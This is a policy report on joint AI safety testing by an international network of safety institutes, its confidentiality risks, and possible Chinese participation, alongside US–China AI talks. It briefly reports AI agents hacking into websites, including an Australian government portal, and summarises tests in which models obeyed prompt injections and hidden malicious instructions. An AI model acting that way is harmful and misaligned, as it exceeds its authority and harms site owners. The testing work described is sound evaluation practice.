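Since 2024 the network's members have reported on three joint testing exercises. The testers mostly ran published tests on open-weight models, mainly to work out common testing methods rather than to judge the models. A Chinese tester who took part would have learned a good deal about how the institutes work, but little that would help anyone build or misuse an AI system, except perhaps from some of the hacking tests.

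| Exercise | First results | Main models tested | Subjects | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, performance across languages | 14 | United States, UK, Singapore |
| Multilingual | February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards, hacking | 10 | Singapore, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan; the UK for hacking |
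| AI agents | July 2025 | Four unnamed models | Fraud, data leaks, hacking | 9 | Singapore; the UK, the EU and Australia for hacking |

### What the members tested

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between good models. They used them anyway because they wanted to study the process of joint testing.

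On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first scored 89.9%, the British 94.8% and the Americans 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The gap in reading comprehension was larger. The Americans scored 82.7, more than nine points above the British with the same model, because they had written more detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step.

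Singapore, Japan and the UK led the multilingual exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged across languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks.

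That exercise also had a hacking part, which Vij and colleagues leave out. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a short summary for the Paris summit, describes it. The UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on an internal benchmark that France developed. With ten attempts at each item, this came to 800 runs on Cybench, in English and Korean, and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The summary contains no scores for either benchmark.

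The exercise on AI agents was the largest. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language, along with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction. Others were easy to carry out carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password. On average, the larger, closed model behaved acceptably in 46% of cases and the smaller, open-weight model in 23%.

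In the hacking part of the agent exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia tested two other open-weight models. These solved about 68% and 57% of the tasks in Intercode, an easier public benchmark, but only about 10% and 8% of those in Cybench. The testers varied the instructions, the tools and the randomness of the models' output. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each task made almost no difference.

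The United States helped lead the pilot, but its part in the later exercises is less clear. According to the Paris summary, it contributed to the hacking analysis in the multilingual exercise, yet neither full report lists it among the participants. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, one more than the full reports name. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that American representatives attended the network's meeting in July 2025. For the agent exercise, the members used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written and posted on GitHub. If Washington's main worry is that China would learn American testing methods, the pilot probably revealed more of them than either later exercise did.

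The network seems not to have run a fourth exercise. Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller one together, on whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work. It tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding, and covered five kinds of leak (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely.

### Mandarin without a Chinese institute

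Australia did the Mandarin testing in both the network's multilingual exercise and its agent exercise. In the multilingual exercise, Australia's reviewers found that both models did worse in Chinese than in English. Some kinds of prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the model's original instructions, succeeded more than half the time. The models also sometimes missed obvious problems. For example, they refused to help a drug dealer take revenge on customers who had not paid, but did not recognise that selling the drugs was illegal.

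Australia found a similar gap in the agent exercise. The larger model handled 38% of openly malicious fraud tasks safely in Mandarin, compared with 56% in English. But the smaller model did better in Mandarin on harmless tasks involving sensitive information, mainly because it often failed to finish the English ones for technical reasons. A score like this combines safety with competence, so someone who saw only the percentages could easily misread it.

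Canada covered Cantonese in the multilingual exercise, using the Hong Kong form and a smaller set of questions. A Chinese institute could have improved this work, particularly by writing new questions about fraud or crime in China instead of translating foreign ones. But the members could clearly test in Chinese without its help.

The network did not test a Chinese model in either the pilot or the multilingual exercise. The three models tested came from two American companies, Meta and Google, and a French one, Mistral. Seah and colleagues do not name the models in the agent exercise, so an outsider cannot tell whether any was Chinese, though a participant would presumably know.

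### The multilingual exercise step by step

The safeguard part of the multilingual exercise is the best documented, and it shows fairly well what participants see that readers do not.

The members first chose two models to test, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but labelled their scores "Model A" and "Model B", so the public cannot tell which scores belong to which model. They also chose a third model to mark the answers, after small trials of its cost and performance, but did not name it. Participants would have known more about these choices, but the information was hardly secret, since anyone can download the two tested models and repeat the test.

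The members then took 699 prompts from three existing datasets, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated the prompts into nine languages, usually by machine and then by hand, but translated only part of the set into some languages. Small translation errors could change what a prompt tested. In one Malay prompt, "forge" someone's handwriting became "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. The members have published the datasets, so a participant would only have gained by seeing the drafts and hearing the arguments over wording.

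Singapore then experimented with the settings, including the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), the maximum length of an answer, and the instructions for the model that did the marking. Vij and colleagues mention these trials only briefly. A participant could have asked which settings failed and why, and avoided repeating the mistakes.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages with Moonshot, an open-source testing tool. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing set-ups. Repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results, so the members analysed a single run for each language. Participants received the models' complete answers for the languages they reviewed, while readers see a few examples, some shortened. Some answers contained harmful advice, but since the models and questions were public, an outsider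 could have produced much the same material.

The marking model first labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. Human reviewers then made their own judgements. In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair he had from a named man. The tested model gave practical advice along with some legal warnings. The marking model labelled the answer acceptable because of the warnings, but the human reviewer rejected it because the advice seemed to encourage the test. This was the most common kind of disagreement. Overall, the marking model and human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 10.6% of Mandarin ones.

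The reviewers wrote down their reasons whenever they disagreed with the marking model. A Chinese participant would probably have learned most from these notes, because they show where each government's testers draw the line between information and help with wrongdoing. The other members would also have learned where China's testers draw that line.

Singapore's team then compared the results. When reviewers found an answer acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the model had given different answers in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, the reviewers had judged similar answers differently. National law also complicated the testing. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada. Participants would have heard such disputes in full before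 the members agreed on their published findings.

Access to the logs can be useful even after the results are published. In Seah and colleagues' detailed analysis of the agent exercise, a higher temperature worsened Model E's performance and hardly affected Model F's. Their list of key findings reverses the two models. The detailed analysis is probably right, since several separate results support it, but a participant could check the logs to be sure.

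### What anyone can now read

The members have turned much of this experience into public advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), completed in July, tells evaluators to check automatic marking against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automatic marking can tempt evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they set out to measure.

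The guidance also recommends that evaluators read individual questions where they can and use enough of them to detect a real difference. Having too few questions was a problem in the agent exercise, where a gap of two percentage points in one language amounted to about three tasks. The guidance also covers contamination, in which a model scores higher than it should because it saw the test during training. Evaluators can reduce that risk by keeping the questions or answers private.

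The members' February statement, published by AISI, deals more with reporting. In it, they recommend that evaluators describe each test separately, check transcripts for faults, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand. In July, individual institutes added papers on three of the questions the statement had left open. For example, according to AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision their work will inform, then run light tests to see whether anything needs a closer look.

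The July guidance does not cover agents, but it directs readers to several public guides that do, including one from the American testing organisation METR. A Chinese institute can already use all of these documents, but it cannot ask the people who wrote the guidance how they would handle a difficult case.

### Which information is risky to share

The Canadian institute's July paper gives two reasons for withholding some material: someone could misuse it, or it could contaminate later tests. A rival developer could also use it to improve its own models. These three dangers suggest a rough order of risk, from lowest to highest.

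| Information | Role in the exercises so far | Main danger if shared |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional lessons, definitions and test software | Central to all three | Little, since most of it is public |
| Unpublished test questions | France's hacking benchmark | Developers could train models on them |
| Elicitation techniques | Basic ones, such as better instructions | Advanced ones could help rivals improve models or attackers defeat safeguards |
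| Detailed results on cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Hacking only | They could show an attacker which model to use and how |
| Pre-deployment access | None reported | It could expose a company's secrets and a model's weaknesses before anyone has fixed them |

The order is only approximate because each row covers a wide range. Private mathematics questions are worth protecting, but revealing them would mainly hurt the institute that wrote them. A reader could learn something from a private question about making a pathogen more dangerous, so it belongs much nearer the bottom of the table.

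Elicitation methods vary even more in sensitivity. The American team in the pilot gained its advantage in reading comprehension with clearer instructions and step-by-step reasoning, techniques any competent Chinese developer would already know. A reliable way of making a model ignore its safeguards is far more sensitive, because it might work on several companies' models and an attacker could use it at once.

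The danger of sharing results comes mostly from the details. UK AISI and CAISI have published headline scores for Chinese and American models on hacking tests. Nobody could learn to hack from a score alone, but someone might from a complete transcript of a successful attack. Participants in a joint exercise usually work with transcripts because they use them to find errors. None of the three exercises tested whether models would help with chemical or biological weapons, where even partial results could be sensitive.

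### Why companies make agreements with single institutes

The riskiest information in the table has largely stayed outside the network. Developers usually arrange access to unreleased models with one institute at a time. In August 2024, for instance, the US institute signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release.

A company has good reasons to prefer working with a single institute. It can agree with that institute on which version of the model to provide, for how long, whether to remove safeguards for the test, and who may see the results. If something leaks, it knows whom to ask. With ten governments, it would have to trust ten sets of staff, computer systems and secrecy laws. The network would also be hard to contract with, because it has no permanent secretariat and its members have no binding duty to keep one another's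 secrets.

Governments have similar reasons to keep some testing to themselves. On the day the network launched, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a separate taskforce, known as TRAINS, to test AI models for national security risks. Its subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce brought together the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, but none of the network's other members.

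A seat would therefore not have given China access to unreleased American models, any more than it gave Kenya access. The more realistic danger is that a British or American tester who has examined an unreleased model under a private agreement might reveal something about it while discussing methods with colleagues from other institutes, though this could also happen with the present members.

### Where the security objection holds

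In the pilot and the work on safeguards in different languages, a Chinese participant would have seen other teams' code, raw answers and disagreements, all about public tests and mostly about models that anyone could download. Both projects therefore offer almost no support for the argument, made by opponents of Chinese membership, that knowledge of testing helps attackers and rivals.

France's internal benchmark is the best example of sensitive material that joint testing could have revealed. It contained 13,000 hacking prompts, and participants analysed detailed records of the runs. If a Chinese institute had seen the prompts and passed them to a developer, France could no longer have trusted the benchmark's results for that developer's models. The members could have avoided this by leaving the Chinese institute out of the hacking tests, which were separate from the language work.

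The hacking tests in the agent exercise were less sensitive, because the benchmarks were public and the models were too weak for their transcripts to teach a skilled attacker much. The same exercise would be more sensitive with today's best models. In 2026 the leading American models got through most of a simulated attack on a company network, so a full set of transcripts could give an attacker worked examples of how to break into one.

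The objection is therefore strongest for joint tests that use unreleased models, models with their safeguards switched off, private questions about cyberattacks or weapons, or new ways of defeating safeguards. It also applies to detailed records of highly capable agents at work, even if the benchmark is public. Joint testing will probably produce more of these records, because the members have chosen agents as the next subject for their shared guidance.

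## Whether direct US–China talks make membership less important

China may need a seat in the network less if it can discuss testing with the United States directly. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Trump seems to prefer dealing with Xi alone. On 20 November he said, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

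The opposing view is that a network of technical bodies can outlast any two leaders, and that it gives a voice to countries that build few of the leading models but would suffer if one failed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take a middle position in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the United States and China to start alone and bring in other countries later, but they also call China's exclusion from the network unfortunate.

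### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion turned to politics and trade. Later that year Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they made no formal agreement, and by 2026 the two governments had to restart their dialogue on AI.

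Anthropic's Mythos model helped to revive direct talks between the US and China. In April 2026 the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It shared Mythos with selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences, but none was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave its infrastructure exposed.

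The American and Chinese governments have since described their agreements in noticeably different terms.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments, to promote AI and improve its governance |
| Washington, September 2026 | A Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | A China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel |
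| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in major military operations | More communication and coordination, to keep AI under human control |

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of the Beijing summit, and China's foreign ministry gave the Chinese one, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent also said the Americans would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world". China would then be adopting methods it had not helped to write, which is also its problem with the network.

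The US and Chinese accounts from September differ mainly over what to call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump did not seem eager for new rules. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reported that before the meeting he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

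In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would bring the talks much closer to the network's work. He also said that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

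Nine days later, the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen produced little detail. Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that, in China's account, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks. The US government had not yet published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared the next day, so the American version comes mostly from interviews and Trump's press conference. The Straits Times reported that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters' summary of the Chinese account mentions human control in general but no separate promise about military operations.

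Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In these statements, neither side mentioned the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected.

### The incident channel and the Miami summit

There is no public sign that the incident channel is working yet. In September the two governments agreed to "establish" it. VOA noted that Bessent's November speech left unclear whether it was operating. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described only an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, which is weaker than the September wording.

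The two sides must still settle basic details. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions are what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end". A stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion and a market crash might all count, and each would need different people to answer the call.

The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives an example of when the channel would be useful. If AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, the government responsible would need to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. A message from a senior official would help, but specialists would probably also have to use the agents' logs to explain what had happened. The network's members have practised reading such logs together, but without China.

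Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss the details at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States has reduced the G20's agenda, and *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who expected the summit to be largely a setting for the two leaders to meet. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (WLRN, 2026) mentions AI only as a topic at a university forum a few days earlier. Any progress on testing or the incident channel would therefore more likely come from Trump and Xi's meeting than from a G20 agreement.

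Britain coordinates the network and takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, so it could put AI testing before a group that includes China. But its possible priorities so far are public debt, reform of international finance, private investment and development banks, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*.

### How the two forums compare

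| | US–China talks | The network |
|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Mainly leaders and ministers so far | Government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU |
| Technical depth | Testing practices they may exchange | Three joint exercises and published guidance |
| Confidentiality | Only two governments, but they are rivals | Ten members, with no binding duty of secrecy |
| Durability | Relies heavily on two leaders | Has continued through a change of US president and a change of name |
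| Other members' voice | None | A seat each, but no published voting rule |

MacCarthy and Schonander would like the bilateral talks to become more technical, with regular meetings between specialists on cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The specialists would compare ways to test models before release, make them follow users' intentions and keep them within safe environments. As proposed, these meetings would cover more than the network's joint exercises, none of which has tested whether models would help with biological or chemical weapons.

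But governments learn much more from running a test together than from describing their methods to each other. The teams in the network's pilot exercise had to compare code and logs to find out why their scores differed. American and Chinese officials could exchange best practices for years without noticing a problem like that.

American experts also disagree about what the talks should try to achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would restrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious for now. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country shares what it has learned and improves its own safety without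 waiting for concessions. Such talks would work much like the network, but with only two members.

Delegates would need both authority and technical knowledge. There are rumours that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top decision-making committee. He could commit the Chinese government to far more than a laboratory could, but he would need experts beside him to avoid repeating the problems of the Geneva talks. Most of the network's members, by contrast, have the experts but cannot require a company to do anything.

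Confidentiality is easier to protect in bilateral talks, because each government can decide exactly what to tell the other and a leak is easier to trace between two parties. But the United States would be sharing secrets with the country it most wants to keep them from. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and quote Triolo calling the idea "politically radioactive". A Chinese official would be no more likely to examine an unreleased American model through these talks than through the network.

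The talks also depend on the relationship between Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that nothing would go wrong between their countries while both remained in power, according to The Straits Times, but Trump has only about two years left in office. American interest in the talks may also depend on the US staying ahead. Bessent said in May that he did not think the talks would take place if China were leading. If Chinese models caught up, US officials might lose confidence in the talks just when comparing tests mattered most.

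Still, the talks are more durable than those in Geneva were. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still met. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable when they build institutions that spare presidents from intervening in every dispute. The network is already such an institution for testing methods, but the dialogue has not yet produced one.

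The other difference is that bilateral talks leave out countries that AI incidents may affect. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times. Australia would not have received a warning through a direct line between Washington and Beijing. Network membership does not guarantee a warning either, because members have no binding duty to report incidents, but it does give Australia regular contact with American testers.

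The UK, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya also have a say in the network but not in the bilateral talks. British and Singaporean staff have helped to design its joint tests. Kenya and South Korea can at least raise concerns before the members agree on guidance. If the United States and China settled the methods by themselves, all four would have to accept those methods or develop others without the two countries that build most of the leading models.

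### Other members' contacts with China

Some members have already worked with Chinese testers without waiting for the United States to lead. The known examples are the UK institute's 2024 meeting with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Singapore's red-teaming with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singapore's project is the more useful precedent because it involved testing, not just discussion.

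Kenya belongs to both the Network and WAICO. WAICO has no plans to test models, so joining it has not given Kenya a testing partner. Kenya could still use its place in both groups to tell Chinese officials which safety problems matter to African users.

These contacts are too limited to replace Chinese membership. An arrangement between China and Singapore does not give Britain or Kenya the results, and it may end when the project does. But members can continue such projects if the US–China talks stall, provided they do not pass on confidential information from American companies or CAISI.

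### Whether the talks could lead to a role in the network

The bilateral talks could make Chinese participation easier if they bring American and Chinese testers together. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks might eventually grow into a wider forum where specialists from different governments stay in regular contact. They offer the network as a model for this forum rather than as the body China should join. But if American and Chinese testers had already compared methods and kept each other's information confidential, the other members would have some evidence to support inviting China.

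Direct talks would give the network's American testers experience of working with Chinese ones only if the American side involved CAISI. Bessent, who has described the plans for the dialogue in most detail, runs the Treasury, while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. Press reports of his November speech do not say which office would exchange testing practices with China. If diplomats or Treasury officials did it without CAISI, the exchange might still improve relations between the two governments.

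Trump and Bessent seem to want a different outcome, in which the two powers manage the risks and everyone else follows. At his press conference on 20 November, Trump portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told the newspaper that Washington appears to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

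Direct talks with Washington might satisfy much of Beijing's interest in membership. China would get contact with the American government, which matters more to it than contact with most of the network's other members, without accepting a junior place in a group it did not help to found. The other members would still need the network to develop common methods for their own languages and laws, because they would have no reason to expect Washington and Beijing to write those for them.

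The talks could also fail and make membership harder to obtain. A serious dispute over chips, espionage or Taiwan could end them, and an American administration that had just stopped talking to China would be unlikely to support its admission. Other members could continue their own projects with Chinese institutions, but they would probably not risk losing CAISI's cooperation to give China a seat.

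Trump's dislike of global AI rules is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because the network does not regulate anyone and his administration has kept CAISI in it. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump's objection applies much more directly to any binding rules the UN might adopt, and the UN is where Beijing would prefer to govern AI.

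It therefore gives Washington no good reason to exclude China from the network's technical work. The stronger American objections are about China itself, and three summits have not removed them. In urgent incidents, a working channel between the two governments would be far more useful to China than a seat in the network. On testing, the talks have so far produced only Bessent's stated expectation, and they will not substitute for the network until American and Chinese testers have run the same test on the same model and compared results.

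## What an observer or partial role in joint testing could look like

China could run tests alongside the network's members without becoming a member. In November 2024, Adan and colleagues proposed dividing the network's participants into tiers, partly so that members could work with Chinese testers while keeping the Chinese government out of their decisions. The network has not announced such a structure. The proposal is still the most detailed plan for a limited Chinese role, but it leaves open questions such as who would choose the models and what would happen if the two sides disagreed about a result.

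### Core members, associates and observers

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent national body | Votes, leads working groups and uses everything the members share | Takes part in all activities and helps run the network, for example by hosting meetings |
| Associate member | Countries whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety | Joins working groups, uses some shared resources and follows decisions without a vote | Contributes to working groups and shares relevant information |
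| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies and perhaps individuals | Joins particular projects and uses selected resources | Gives expert advice and supports public engagement |

Adan and colleagues see two ways to fit China into these tiers. The members could admit its government as an associate, which would let them cooperate where interests overlap without committing them to work with China on subjects such as human rights. If they did not want the government as a whole, they could admit particular Chinese institutions or people as observers. Adan and colleagues suggest the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, as well as Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, who all co-wrote a paper with foreign scientists on managing extreme AI risks.

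The associate tier is an odd place for China because it is meant for beginners. Adan and colleagues would also open it to countries that do substantial safety work but that core members hesitate to work with closely because of weak cybersecurity or geopolitics. That makes the tier partly a political category. A strict reading of the rule for core members would also have put two founders, Kenya and Australia, in the same tier as China, because neither had an institute in November 2024. Any government that risks demotion has a reason to oppose tiers altogether.

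Adan and colleagues also suggest project groups that run for a fixed time and produce one thing, such as a particular evaluation. This part of the proposal is easier to use because the network could set up such a group without first agreeing on tiers. If working with a Chinese institution went badly, the trouble would end with the project, and the members would know not to repeat it.

To manage the network's growth, CSIS suggested that candidates should first show a minimum of expertise and capacity, and that the network could reach other interested countries through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD or the G20. China would probably meet the expertise requirement, so the proposal would not settle whether the members wanted China involved.

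CSIS also reported that, just before its launch, the network by default either made decisions by consensus or let members opt in to what interested them. A few willing members could invite a Chinese partner to an opt-in project, but the United States could block the invitation if the project required consensus.

Later proposals, including MacCarthy and Schonander's, focus on direct US–China contact. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that technical staff for the planned channel could work through existing safety institutions. That might put CAISI's staff in regular contact with Chinese counterparts, but they would be warning each other about incidents rather than running tests.

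### Four roles compared

These ideas, and the contacts that already exist, suggest four roles for Chinese participants.

| Role | What it sees | What it contributes | Who can end it | Political cost to the members | Political cost to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited scientist | The meetings and drafts in the invitation | Personal expertise | The hosts, the scientist, or a Chinese employer or ministry | Low | Low, but the scientist has no authority to speak for China |
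| Institutional observer | Papers and selected resources of particular working groups | Advice, benchmarks and Chinese-language questions | The core members or the Chinese side | Moderate: they would be admitting a state-linked body | Moderate: it would have no say in decisions |
| Partner in one time-limited project | Code, questions and raw answers from that project | Test runs and reviewers | Either side, or the agreed end date | Moderate: they would publish results jointly with a Chinese body | Moderate: a Chinese model might do badly in public |
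| Associate member | Working-group papers, some shared resources and the members' decision-making | Regular staff time and relevant information | The core members or Beijing | High: they would formally recognise the Chinese government as a participant | High: it would publicly rank below much smaller countries |

Chinese experts already attended some of the 2024 San Francisco meetings as invited scientists. Private research cooperation goes back further. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, when China overtook the UK. Most American work in the field still has no foreign co-authors. An invited scientist can explain how Chinese testers think, but cannot promise that an institute will run a test or publish the result.

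An institutional observer could speak for a laboratory. But observers mostly read and comment, so a Chinese institution could learn from the members' papers for years without showing whether it was reliable, a weakness that matters to sceptics of China.

A project partner has to produce results that the other teams can check. Relative to what they would have to reveal, members would learn more about a Chinese institution from this role than from the other three. Associate membership would add regular contact, but it would be much more difficult politically and hard to withdraw quietly.

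### Partial attendance and expert panels

China's most direct experience of a partial role was at Bletchley, where it took part publicly only on the first day. Its science ministry said that the vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had also attended the second day. When Reuters asked why he was absent from that day's public events, the ministry referred the question to the British government, whose spokesperson would not comment on individual countries.

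Sunak considered the arrangement a success. According to Reuters, he told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China at all and others had thought it would never agree to anything. "Both were wrong," he said. Bletchley shows that organisers can admit China to one part of an event, get its agreement to a text there and keep another part for a smaller group. But three years later, Wu's status on the second day is still unclear. A Chinese partner in a testing project would need written terms, so that neither government could later describe the role differently.

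The International AI Safety Report is a clearer example. Britain asked each of the 30 countries it had invited to Bletchley to nominate an expert for the report's advisory panel. According to the UK government, China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) and the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) both list him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) still lists China among the countries that nominated panel members, but does not list the United States.

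The panel members give "technical feedback only" and do not endorse any policy. So Beijing has been willing to send an expert to a project Britain started, in which he had no power over policy. The precedent is limited, though, because commenting on a draft is much less sensitive than running tests and comparing raw answers.

Zeng has also worked with foreign experts on a Chinese-led project, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led in November 2026. Zeng represented Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The contributors included CAICT, Alibaba Cloud and the international group AI Safety Connect. Two Chinese scientists also sit on the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, which released its first report on 1 July 2026. One is Jian Wang, the founder of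 Alibaba Cloud, according to Fudan University (2026).

### Three applications from 2004

China's record in other international bodies is useful because it applied to three of them in the same year, with three different results.

| Body | China's application | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 26 January 2004 | Member in May 2004 |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | February 2004 | Observer in February 2005, member in June 2007 |
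| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | July 2004 | No consensus in October 2004; still under review in 2026 |

FATF sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It invited China to attend as an observer after the Chinese authorities committed to its recommendations. FATF (2005) said on 11 February that it looked forward to working with them "to achieve membership". A few days later Li Ruogu, an official at China's central bank, said that China hoped to become a full member, according to Central Banking's *Li says China hopes to join FATF*.

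China passed its first anti-money-laundering law in late 2006 and issued more detailed rules on 11 June 2007. Later that month, FATF announced that China had joined. Reuters' *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007) quotes FATF's statement, which praised "remarkable progress" but said that much work remained in key areas. China had also proposed a programme to fix the problems found in an assessment of its systems.

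China spent 28 months as an observer at FATF and changed its laws during that time. It might have passed some of them anyway, but the prospect of membership gave it a reason to act. FATF also had written recommendations and a way to assess whether a country followed them, while the network has neither. If the network's members wanted observer status to change Chinese conduct, they would have to write down what China should do, such as publishing test results for major models, and who would check.

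The MTCR is a voluntary group of governments that restrict exports of missiles and related technology. Talks about possible Chinese membership began on 10 February 2004, according to Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. China applied in July, but the members could not agree to admit it when they met in Seoul from 6 to 8 October. According to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, a US official said of China's export controls, "They're not there yet." In the weeks before the meeting, the United States had sanctioned eight Chinese companies, one of which it specifically accused of spreading missile technology.

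The members did not take up the question at their next annual meeting, in Madrid in September 2005, according to an Arms Control Association article on China Digital Times. Washington was still opposed in 2006. Since 2001 it had imposed 50 sanctions on 25 Chinese entities over deals with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK*. Existing members must all agree to admit a new one, so American opposition alone was enough to keep China out. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* page, which NTI stopped updating in April 2026, still describes China's application as under review.

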